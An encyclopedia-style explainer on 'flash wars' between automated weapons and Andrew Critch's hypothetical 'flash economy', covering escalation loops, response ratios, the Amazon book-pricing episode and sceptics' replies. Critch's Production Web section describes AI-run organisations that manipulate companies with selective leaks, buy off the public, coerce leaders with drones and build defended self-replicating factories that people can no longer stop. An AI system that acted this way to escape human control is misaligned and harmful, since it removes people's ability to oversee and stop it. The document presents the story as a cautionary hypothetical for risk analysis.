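# Flash War and Its Economic Counterpart, the Flash Economy

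## What a flash war and a flash economy are

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems on rival sides escalate faster than people can intervene. The systems could be armed drones, missile defences, cyber weapons or the software that advises commanders. A flash economy is an economy of automated firms that people lose control of within months, while most people benefit from it. Both are hypothetical. Strategists have discussed flash wars since the mid-2010s, mostly as a hazard of weapons that choose their own targets. The idea of a flash economy comes from a 2021 essay by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who told stories of both and argued that they share a structure.

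The word "flash" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An automated sale interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and the US stock market briefly lost nearly 10 percent of its value (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*).

### Escalation, the loop and crisis tools

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) uses the word both for the step from peace to war and for an increase in violence during a war, especially the move from conventional to nuclear weapons. Escalation is inadvertent when no leader intended it. A flash war is normally inadvertent, even though leaders knowingly built and switched on the systems involved.

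A person's ability to stop a machine depends on their position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the usual definitions in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A person is in the loop when the machine performs a task and waits for approval before continuing. The American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over military bases, tracks and aims by itself, but a soldier has to authorise each shot. A person is on the loop when the machine continues unless someone halts it. At least 30 countries have air and rocket defences with such a mode, because a salvo can arrive faster than an operator can approve each interception. A person is out of the loop when nobody can supervise the machine and intervene before it has finished its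 task. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home.

These positions matter because they determine how long a failing weapon can keep doing damage before the failure is corrected. They apply to individual tasks, so one weapon can combine several. For example, a missile may choose its own route to a target that a person has picked.

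A decision aid is software that detects threats, ranks targets or recommends actions for a person who formally decides. That person is in the loop, but may know little about the situation beyond what the software reports. Pre-delegation means that a government authorizes a subordinate or a machine in advance to use force.

Governments and stock exchanges already have some tools for containing a crisis. A hotline is a standing direct line between two governments or militaries. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known one after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as advance notice of an exercise or a rule of conduct at sea, that lowers the chance that one side misreads the other. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

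### The history of the term

The phrase "flash war" goes back at least to 13 April 2015, when Scharre addressed United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the text of his address, argues that most debate up to then had concerned the conduct of war, and that delegates should also ask what might start one. Scharre suggested that autonomous weapons could interact as unexpectedly as trading algorithms had in the 2010 crash, especially because states will not show each other their algorithms. He asked for agreed "rules of the road" as a confidence-building measure and concluded that "a 'flash war' would benefit no one". A briefing paper that Scharre and colleagues wrote for delegates the same month also makes the comparison with the crash, warns of "unwanted or unintended escalation" and suggests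 "human circuit breakers", but does not use the phrase "flash war".

Writers discussed the idea of a flash war for a while without using the name. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, cited trading algorithms as a cautionary tale in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* in 2016, and thought an uncontrolled escalation from crisis to war entirely possible. A year later Altmann and Sauer described the mechanism in more detail, though their article never uses the term "flash war". In their scenario, two rivals deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other during a severe crisis. The control software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, and may counter-attack because a swarm that waits could be destroyed. Sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame, or an abrupt manoeuvre by the other side, could then be enough to start the fighting.

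The name took hold in 2018. Scharre's book *Army of None* had a part titled "Flash War", with chapters on an arms race in speed and on autonomy in cyberspace. That September, he called the prospect "downright disastrous" in Foreign Policy (2018). But in a talk about the book (Carnegie Council, *Army of None*), he said that flash wars at the physical level were "probably not that plausible", since ships and vehicles move slowly enough for people to begin to react. He worried much more about cyberspace, where programs can exchange attacks within milliseconds.

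By the end of 2018, the term "flash war" also covered wars that people order. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers writing in the military journal *PRISM*, opened an article with a fictional "flash war" in May 2024, in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused the war, including the leaders who authorised the exchange. This danger differs from that of drones firing on drones, and requiring a person to approve every shot would not remove it.

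### Critch's flash wars

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) discusses both possibilities. It describes two countries, A and B, that each develop AI to monitor the other's arsenal of nuclear missiles or autonomous weapons, hoping to deter an attack by being able to see it coming. The story then splits into two versions.

In version 1a, each country sets its detection system to retaliate without human involvement as soon as it registers an attack, annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

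In version 1b, each country appoints human delegates to watch the system's output and publicly instructs them to retaliate just as totally if they perceive an attack. Country A's system malfunctions again and misinforms one of the teams. The delegates retaliate as instructed, and everyone dies.

Neither version involves much back-and-forth escalation. Scharre worried that systems could interact unpredictably, perhaps even when none of them was faulty. In Critch's stories, a single fault is enough to cause a flash war because both governments have already committed to total retaliation. Speed also matters, mainly because, as Critch notes, a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace.

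*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could cause "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. One of its scenarios is a war between states. Robots make mining, farming and manufacturing cheap at home, so countries need each other less, diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and preparations for war increase. Militaries station many millions of drones along contested borders. Human operators command the drones at first, then hand almost all control to AI systems that can coordinate tens of millions of machines at once.

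A flash war is triggered by leaders' habit of trying to look tough in negotiations by tightening their defence policies. They write these policies directly into their drones' software as "red lines", boundaries whose violation sets off an attack without further orders. The policies are narrow at first, but they prescribe excessive counterattacks. When one side crosses a red line, the other side's response crosses a deeper red line of the first side, whose drones respond in turn. Reversing this process is difficult in practice, and leaders who try look weak to their own voters. The automated conflicts multiply until they merge into a global war, and the machines can go on fighting as the people behind them die out.

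Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional omnicide because the weapons are intended to kill somebody. They compare it to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for killing bystanders. In escalation terminology, however, the war is inadvertent, since no leader wanted one on that scale. It is also only partly "flash". Each exchange between drone fleets ends before anyone could intervene, but the war as a whole seems to last long enough for politicians to notice it and want out. Domestic politics then helps keep them in it.

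### The process behind the stories

Critch wrote versions 1a and 1b as a pair to vary who makes the fatal decision while keeping the outcome the same. He calls what they share a robust agent-agnostic process, which is a process that tends to run to completion no matter which agents carry out its steps.

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust, because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic, because the people in front choose the way, but who is in front can change several times during the walk. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Critch argues that, similarly, realigning or shutting down one AI system or one company may fail to stop a dangerous process, and that changing the conditions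 under which everybody acts may even be easier. He expects any such process to have a control loop, a pressure that brings it back on course after a disturbance, but he advises against thinking of the process itself as an agent with aims. He identifies the process in the flash wars as the deterrence of threats with threats, and in the economy as competitive pressure to produce.

### The flash economy

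The flash economy is the fourth version of a story that Critch calls the Production Web. The sequence of events takes years in the first three versions but little more than a year in this one. In one of the slower versions, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, whereas in the other two, companies bypass the banks. All three end with a network of companies that no longer needs people and that people can no longer stop. Critch acknowledges that the blogger Scott Alexander described a similar idea in 2016, a self-contained network of companies without humans that he called the "ascended economy."

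On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. To get people using it, the company also releases free software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that look for profitable deals between businesses, arrange them by email and take a cut. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Better bargaining earns more GasCoin, so the DAOs buy computing power from human companies and experiment with new methods.

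By day 90 many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably and can infer private information. One sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100 such sites begin to leak true facts about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and customers receive many free goods and services. Few people apart from well-connected executives and some government agencies notice how much of the economy now passes through automated bargaining. Before anyone can organise opposition, DAOs have contracted for mines, robots and well-defended factories, and construction starts within the first six months.

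In the second half of the year, one DAO, rich from the stock market, buys control of large property companies and builds free solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by month 12. It also sets up robotic farms. As house prices fall, homeowners who might press for regulation receive cars, yachts or new houses. Some governments are uneasy, but they coordinate more slowly than they would against a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

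Early in year two, a DAO brokers the abolition of nuclear weapons after armed drones visit some of the leaders involved, and the public celebrates. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. A single factory would have roughly 280,000 descendants within a week if none shut down. The three DAOs divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting one another. By the time people agree that the system works against their survival, they can't stop it, because its facilities are too well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run out.

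Critch takes no position on how fast this could happen, so the dates are best read as illustration. A commenter who admired the essay pointed out that all the versions assume firms nearly always adopt the most efficient option available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt. The fourth version depends most on this assumption, because it gives almost every major company only 150 days to sign up.

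### What is in dispute

Writers disagree about whether a flash war is plausible. Altmann and Sauer think opposing swarms could start a war over a false signal, whereas Scharre, who did most to spread the term, doubts that a flash war could happen outside cyberspace. Much depends on how far governments would let machines act without human approval, and on whether leaders would have time to call a halt between exchanges.

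A flash war and a flash economy may not be the same kind of process, although Critch treats them as two cases of one phenomenon. A war does obvious harm from its first minutes, while the flash economy he describes makes nearly everyone better off for most of a year.

The last question is whether the remedies for one would work for the other. Hotlines and confidence-building measures depend on two governments that can recognise a crisis and would both rather avoid war. A flash economy involves many firms and a contented public, so it is unclear who would call whom, or when anyone would see a reason to.

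## The view that machines could start a war nobody ordered

Several strategists think that two armed forces could end up in a war that neither government chose, even if nearly every machine on both sides worked as its builders intended. This could happen if the two sides' systems react to each other and people are too slow to step in. Scharre made this case about autonomous weapons in general, and Altmann and Sauer made it about swarms of armed drones. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that a very fast conventional war could push the losing side towards nuclear weapons. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an American army officer, a mathematician and a lecturer in military ethics extend the argument to software that only gives advice.

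All of them describe a risk rather than forecast a war. Horowitz and colleagues say they know of no war that began by accident.

### How the loop runs

Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, have stationed automated weapons within range of each other during a crisis. One of Blue's sensors detects sunlight flashing off metal, and the software scores it as a probable rocket launch. The score is above a threshold that Blue's officers set months earlier, so Blue's weapons fire at the apparent source without waiting for human approval.

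Red's sensors now register incoming fire. Red has no record of the flash and no way to tell that Blue fired by mistake, so this looks like an unprovoked attack. The reading crosses Red's threshold, and Red's weapons fire back. Blue's sensors then correctly register incoming fire. The false alarm has caused a real attack, which makes the alarm seem correct. The exchange can now continue without further errors, and a Blue officer who checks the equipment will find that it works.

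Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a state can take the first step toward war without meaning to. A malfunction can produce an attack that nobody ordered. A weapon can also do exactly what its owner wanted but cross a line that the owner didn't know the rival had drawn. Better engineering helps with malfunctions but does little about the second problem.

A system with a low threshold catches more real attacks but also reacts to more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues expect a government to tolerate more false alarms if it doubts that it could still retaliate after a first strike, since one missed attack might destroy its whole deterrent. Such a government would therefore set a lower threshold.

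When something goes wrong, the other side may not believe it was a mistake. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. The US government called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate.

### Growth and speed

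An exchange grows when the two sides' response ratios multiply to more than one. A side's response ratio is the size of its response divided by the size of the act it answers. Suppose Blue always responds with 1.5 times what it received and Red with 0.6 times. The product is 0.9, so the exchange shrinks by a tenth with every full round. If Red responds with 0.8 times instead, the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows, even though Red still responds with less than it received.

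The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate how any real force behaves. Both sides have a ratio of 1.2, so each response is 1.2 times as large as the act before it. Responses come two seconds apart, and a commander needs two minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt. In that time there are sixty responses, and the last is about 56,000 times (1.2^60) as large as the first act.

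No military has enough weapons for machines to keep escalating until a commander's order to stop arrives. If the first act was a single missile and each side had 1,000, both would run out after little more than a minute, before the order arrived.

With a ratio of 0.9 on both sides, the exchange dies away without anyone needing to intervene quickly. The sixtieth response is less than a five-hundredth the size of the first act, and all the responses together never exceed nine times that act.

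| Response ratio of each side | Time between responses | Responses within two minutes | Size of the latest response (first act = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 seconds | 60 | about 56,000 |
| 1.2 | 30 seconds | 4 | about 2 |
| 1.2 | 6 hours | 0 | no response yet |
| 0.9 | 2 seconds | 60 | about 0.002 |

At one response every six hours, a ratio of 1.2 gives the same growth over sixty responses, but those responses take 15 days. The commander's two minutes are over long before the first response is due. Blue has time to discover that the flash was sunlight, to call Red, or to order its forces to respond with less. The response ratio determines whether a loop runs away, but a slower loop gives people more time to change that ratio.

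These sums leave out politics, distance and supply, which sceptics consider decisive. Size is also a crude measure of a military act. The Forge draws on the work of the strategist Richard Smoke, who argued in the 1970s that an act escalates a conflict when it crosses a limit that both sides recognise, whatever its size. Software that returns less fire than it received could still cross such a limit, for example by killing a pilot in a fight that had so far involved only drones.

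### The book about flies

Two pricing programs ran a loop of this kind in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explains that Amazon lets outside sellers set prices with programs that take competitors' prices into account. The two sellers here were profnath and bordeebook. Eisen, whom Adweek quotes, watched them for days and worked out the rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's.

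The multipliers are consistent with the recorded prices. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives both prices from the first day, $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and the second is 1.270589 times the first. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so the prices rose by almost 27 percent a day. Ten such increases raise the higher first-day price to almost exactly $23,698,655.93.

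Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, dates that peak to 18 April, when profnath noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook promptly cut its own price to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's.

One of the two programs was set to undercut its competitor, yet both prices kept rising. To stop the increase, profnath would have had to price the book at less than about 79 percent of bordeebook's price, but it undercut by only a fraction of a percent. Similarly, a military that always responds with slightly less force than it received can still end up in an escalating exchange if its rival overreacts.

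The loop was also slow. At one round a day, the price would take about seven weeks to climb from $134.97 to its peak, and either seller could have stopped it on any day, but nobody was looking. A slow loop gives people time to intervene, but they must first notice the problem.

Profnath's correction did not last either. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19, according to Anderson. Someone had reset the price but apparently had not changed the rules that drove it up. A ceasefire that left both sides' automatic rules in place would have the same weakness. When Adweek covered the story, profnath no longer had the book in stock, which broke the pricing loop with bordeebook.

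Altmann and Sauer cite the episode and the 2010 flash crash as evidence that runaway interactions between algorithms already happen regularly in civilian life. They add that the episode did no damage because nobody bought the book at that price. A commenter on Anderson's post was also reminded of trading programs and hoped that nothing similar would happen with weapon systems.

The comparison with war is limited because a seller can keep raising a price at no cost, while missiles cost money and run out. But the episode shows that two simple rules can together produce a result that neither owner wanted. Neither seller would have found the problem by testing its own program alone.

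### Why neither side can test the loop

A seller who suspected a problem could have looked up the competitor's prices and worked out the rule, as Eisen did from outside. Militaries can't do this. Blue can measure its own response ratio in exercises, but whether the loop grows depends on Blue's ratio multiplied by Red's. Red keeps its ratio secret because an enemy that knew its exact threshold could operate just below it or trigger it on purpose.

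Blue could build a stand-in for Red's weapons and practise against that. But the stand-in would rest on Blue's guess about Red, and that guess could go out of date overnight. Altmann and Sauer point out that a country could change its weapons' software within minutes of an arms inspection. Weapons that learn from experience might also change their behaviour without anyone deciding they should.

Sauer wrote for the Arms Control Association that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee the rapid sequence of events between two sides' autonomous systems. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this would be true even if American systems did very well in their own tests.

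Peacetime experience is a poor substitute for such a test. Horowitz and colleagues worry that a warning system could perform well for years and earn its users' trust while producing almost no evidence about how it behaves in a crisis. Surprise nuclear attacks would be a particular problem for a machine-learning system because there are no past examples to train it on, so at best it could flag that something looked unusual.

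Writers at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also use the flash crash to argue that autonomous weapons will behave unexpectedly. Trading programs surprised everyone even though they operate in a closely regulated market, where their behaviour should be easier to predict than that of weapons in battle. This is a reasonable argument for expecting surprises, but it leaves open whether they would escalate a conflict or cause weapons to miss, stall or stop working, as untested machines also do.

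### Why governments would let machines respond first

Governments could avoid most of this risk by requiring a person to approve every use of force. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers often talk about keeping humans in the loop, although this is not official policy. He thinks competition could weaken that preference.

A remotely controlled drone has to send data to its operator and wait for an answer. Altmann and Sauer estimate that communication can take up to a few seconds and human deliberation a few minutes. An enemy drone that decides for itself may destroy the slower drone in that time. An enemy can also jam or hijack the radio link. A military might therefore remove the operator even if it thought the operator had better judgement than the machine.

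Altmann and Sauer quote remarks from March 2016 in which Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete. Scharre recalls Work asking how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions but make them faster.

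Pre-delegation can look sensible to each side whatever the other does. Blue may lose its forces in the opening seconds if only Red has delegated, and gains an advantage if only Blue has. Both might prefer that neither did, because then a person would assess a false alarm before a weapon responded to it. But neither can be sure that the other is holding back, particularly when the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting. Scharre calls the result an arms race in speed. He finds a speed limit on warfare appealing, but says he doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

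Horowitz and colleagues consider how this pressure could affect nuclear weapons. They fear that a government fighting a faster opponent could start to lose before it realized it. To guard against this, it might automate more of its launch process, put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch without further permission, or plan to strike first. These measures are meant to deter an attack or ensure that the country can respond to one, but each also removes steps between an incident and nuclear war.

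A government might pre-delegate because it wrongly believed its arsenal was vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that autonomous systems will soon be able to find and destroy all of a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and they explain at length how hard it would be to track even one submarine in the open ocean.

It is uncertain how strong these pressures are in practice. Scharre thinks militaries tend to be conservative about new ways of fighting, partly because they can't know what works until there is a war. He also thinks they gain more from working out how to use a technology well than from getting it first. If he is right, a government has some freedom to refuse a fast system it doesn't trust, though it would have less after seeing another country win a war with one.

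### Armed drones and defences at a border

Automated air and missile defences have existed since at least the 1980s. By themselves they hardly create a loop of attack and counterattack, because a gun that destroys an incoming rocket hits nothing on the other side. A loop can form when the system also fires at the place the rocket came from, because the rival's sensors will register the return fire as an attack on its territory or troops. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems already fire back in this way, which blurs the line between defence and offence.

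Drone swarms like those in Altmann and Sauer's scenario would leave less time to react and put more at risk. In October 2016 the US Defense Department demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones that could make collective decisions and adapt their formation. Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to cases in which both sides have such weapons, so for now it applies to few pairs of rivals. They expect the number to grow because autonomy depends mostly on software and cheap civilian parts.

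Scharre once thought a flash war among ships and vehicles was not very plausible. In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes how it might become plausible over several decades. Machine control would spread from missile defence to a whole front line, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change general instructions but too slow to intervene in the play.

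Scharre also worries about the orders such machines would have. In a crisis, governments often give soldiers vague guidance, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. People can usually work out what that means in their situation. He is not confident that an AI system would understand the consequences of its actions in the same way. He thinks that adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it more brittle.

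A border exchange can also escalate when people make the decisions. The Forge recounts how Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria on 10 February 2018. Israel then struck the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended when Russia intervened.

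The drone mattered, according to the article, because Iran would probably not have risked a pilot on the same mission. But leaders, not machines, chose to retaliate and to make each step go further than the last. The exchange was also slow enough for an outside power to step in. It is therefore evidence that response ratios above one occur in real conflicts, but not that automated weapons would have the same ratios.

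### Cyber systems that strike back

The speed problem is most acute in cyberspace, where governments also seem most willing to delegate to machines. It was one of the two exceptions Work made when he promised to keep lethal decisions away from machines. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and suggested that a future version might also strike back on its own.

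A program that retaliates immediately against a cyberattack can respond only against the apparent source. That source may be a computer the attacker has taken over in another country, and attribution, or establishing who was really behind the attack, takes far longer than the attack itself. A border battery mostly avoids this problem because it can trace a rocket to the place it came from.

Suppose Red attacks Blue through a hospital network in Green, a third country. Blue's program disables the network within a second. Blue has now attacked Green, and Green doesn't know about Red's part in it. If Green's system also responds automatically, a country that had done nothing joins the loop before anyone has worked out how it began.

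A rival might deliberately provoke or widen a conflict between two of its adversaries, which Horowitz and colleagues call catalytic escalation. It could hack an autonomous weapon that belongs to one of them and direct it at targets that both had so far left alone. During intense fighting, the victim would have very little time to ask who had chosen the target.

It is also hard for a program to judge how serious a cyber intrusion will look to the other side. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an autonomous cyber tool could accidentally enter an adversary's strategic military networks during a crisis. Blue might regard this as a minor act of defence that went a little too far, while Red might see it as preparation for disabling its nuclear forces and respond accordingly. The response ratio would be modest by Red's reckoning but enormous by Blue's, and Blue's system would react based on Blue's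 estimate.

This is perhaps the most convincing of the three routes on speed, since neither distance nor ammunition slows the exchange much. How the exchange becomes a war is less clear. To kill large numbers of people, it has to damage something physical or frighten a government into using other weapons. In the second case, leaders are again making a decision, though perhaps a badly informed one.

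### Decision aids and the hurried commander

The third route keeps a person in the loop throughout. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines a system that alerts defenders to Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land on the border between Poland and Lithuania, or to Chinese paratroopers on their way to Taiwan. The system proposes several responses, and commanders have minutes to choose, with no time to verify the warning or consult their contingency plans. They may therefore rely entirely on the software's assessment, which could reduce human judgement to a procedural step.

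The Forge gives a real example of shrinking review time, drawing on reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972*. The Israeli military used software called Lavender in Gaza to identify people as potential targets. Lavender identified more than 37,000 people early in the war, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. This suggests that requiring human approval can be a weak safeguard when software produces decisions faster than people can examine them. It was not a flash war, because Lavender had no rival system in Gaza to escalate against.

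The options on the screen may also favour force. Writers at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expect designers to build military software that maximises the chance of winning. Such software could recommend escalation because it improves the odds in the current battle, without accounting for the larger war that might follow. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Their argument depends on designers choosing that goal, and they could choose a different one.

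Horowitz and colleagues attach more weight to automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine instead of their own judgement. They discuss Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles one night in 1983. His screen reported a launch, although the satellite had detected only a flash. A display that showed "flash" would have left the interpretation to him and made blind trust less likely, but it would have added a step.

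Petrov reported a malfunction anyway. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

Requiring approval slows a loop down. If a commander in the earlier illustration took two minutes to approve each response, the sixty responses would take two hours instead of two minutes, which leaves time for a telephone call. But if both commanders approve every recommendation, the response ratio stays at 1.2 and the exchange grows by the same amount. This is why the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a person in the loop "may only delay rather than prevent" escalation. Approval can do more than delay escalation only if commanders are willing to refuse a response or choose a smaller one than the one recommended.

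Some software could give leaders more time before they had to act. Horowitz and two colleagues think that automated analysis of sensor data might show leaders that no surprise attack is under way, and that more reliable communications could make them less afraid of losing control of their forces. They leave open whether automation will on balance make nuclear war more or less likely, and expect the answer to depend on which tasks governments automate and how well they train the people who use the systems.

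## The view that politics and physical limits govern escalation

Most sceptics accept that automated weapons will sometimes fire at the wrong thing, and some accept that two sides' weapons will fire at each other. They doubt that such a clash would become a war, because leaders would have to decide to widen the fighting, and weapons take time to arrive and eventually run out. In 2025 RAND, an American policy institute, released *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which makes a similar argument.

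### Leaders and the choice to widen a war

Sceptics of flash war can draw support from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found hardly any that he could call accidental. A book chapter from the Hoover Institution quotes him and argues that if war followed a military mishap involving China, it would be because Beijing had decided that the time was right for a war it had long prepared to fight.

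CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) makes the milder claim that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and gives recent examples of restraint. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers. In April Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither led to a full-scale war.

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows that an incident can be inadvertent while the response remains a choice. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and American leaders decided not to retaliate. But *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) notes that President Kennedy also said the United States should bomb the missile sites if the Soviets fired on more planes. Kennedy could still have changed his mind after a second attack. If he had built the same rule into an automatic system, the next attack on a plane would have triggered the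 bombing. His choice would still have caused the escalation, but he would have made it before he knew the circumstances.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has imagined a version of the Cuban missile crisis, which the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retold in September 2026. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba carry autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet ship that tries to break through. If Moscow knew the weapons would fire automatically, the blockade might deter it better, since the decision to start a war would be Moscow's alone. But the Soviets might think the Americans were bluffing, and a technical fault could make the weapons fire when no ship had tried to break through.

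Blainey's record can't settle the question, because in nearly all the wars he studied, people had no machines to which they could delegate decisions to escalate.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, replies that leaders will not delegate the decisions that matter most. He thinks that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to let software decide on a nuclear launch, and that a democratic leader who proposed it would soon lose office. Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to give up control. In China, the power to order a launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

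This argument is persuasive about nuclear launches but less so about the weapons in most flash-war scenarios. Governments have let air defences fire automatically for decades, and a politician who would never delegate a nuclear strike might readily delegate return fire at a border. Singer himself believes AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, and he blames arms racing, misperception and shorter decision times.

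Some sceptics also think the debate is one-sided. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and war concentrates on ethics and risks such as flash wars, and pays less attention to the advantages AI could bring to bargaining between states.

### What automation needs from institutions

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, published in the Texas National Security Review in 2023, makes the broader objection that military automation depends on conditions that war tends to destroy.

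The article divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. A weather program can predict rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. AI has made prediction easy, but prediction still needs good data, and people still have to decide what they want. Companies can usually get good data and decide what they want. A ride-sharing service has records of many earlier trips, a fairly clear aim, and laws that make its customers and competitors more predictable.

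In war, the enemy hides or falsifies data, and each war differs from the last. Governments, armed services and allies also disagree about their goals. Machine learning works best when the pattern it has learned changes slowly. The article points out that if AI made war faster, it would undermine one of the conditions AI needs to work.

The article draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's project for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The software would have to rely on assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. Militaries usually fix such problems in the field, and the US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter. Parnas expected a missile war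 to last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs.

*War Is from Mars* concludes that automation will do best in the most bureaucratic military work, such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. It predicts that AI will make armed forces more dependent on people, who have to maintain the data and keep deciding what the systems are for. It suggests that fully autonomous robot armies may be impossible, and jokes that war at machine speed will always be 10 years away.

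Later events have undercut that joke. According to Singer, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, or about one every four minutes, with AI helping to track and sort them. The article allowed for this, since it expected automation to work on stable, well-defined problems. But air defence at a border is often such a problem, which weakens the sceptics' case.

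A flash war can also happen when automation works badly. Scharre worries about software that nobody can test and that fails the first time it meets an enemy. Parnas's objections might stop a cautious government from deploying such software, but *War Is from Mars* itself says that contractors and military services have reasons to oversell AI. Soldiers may then trust it too much, as an article in The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, also warns.

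The institutional argument is a better reason to doubt a long flash war than a short one. Machines that need constant repair and new instructions could still fight each other for two minutes without people, though they are unlikely to keep fighting for weeks.

### Decision speed and weapon speed

Deciding faster gives a military an advantage only when slow decisions are delaying it. If its weapons or the enemy's take much longer than the decision, using a machine to save a few minutes may not help.

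Suppose an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The defender needs 3 minutes to detect it and 7 minutes to carry out an order to launch its own missiles. The time left for thought is

30 − 3 − 7 = 20 minutes.

A president who orders retaliation one second after a warning and one who orders it after 19 minutes both launch their missiles before the attack lands. The faster president gains almost nothing and gives up 19 minutes in which a radar or a second satellite could reveal a false alarm. A government that expects some of its forces to survive, perhaps on submarines, can wait even longer. Hurrying would make sense only if an earlier response could save more of its own forces or do more damage to the enemy's, and neither is likely once the attacking missiles are in the air.

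The table compares this with other threats, using round numbers for distance and speed and the two-minute decision from the earlier example of the loop. For simplicity, it leaves out the time needed to detect the threat and carry out the order.

| Threat | Distance and speed | Time to arrive | Left after a two-minute decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | 500 km at 55 km/h | about 9 hours | nearly all of it |
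| Intercontinental missile | across an ocean | about 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
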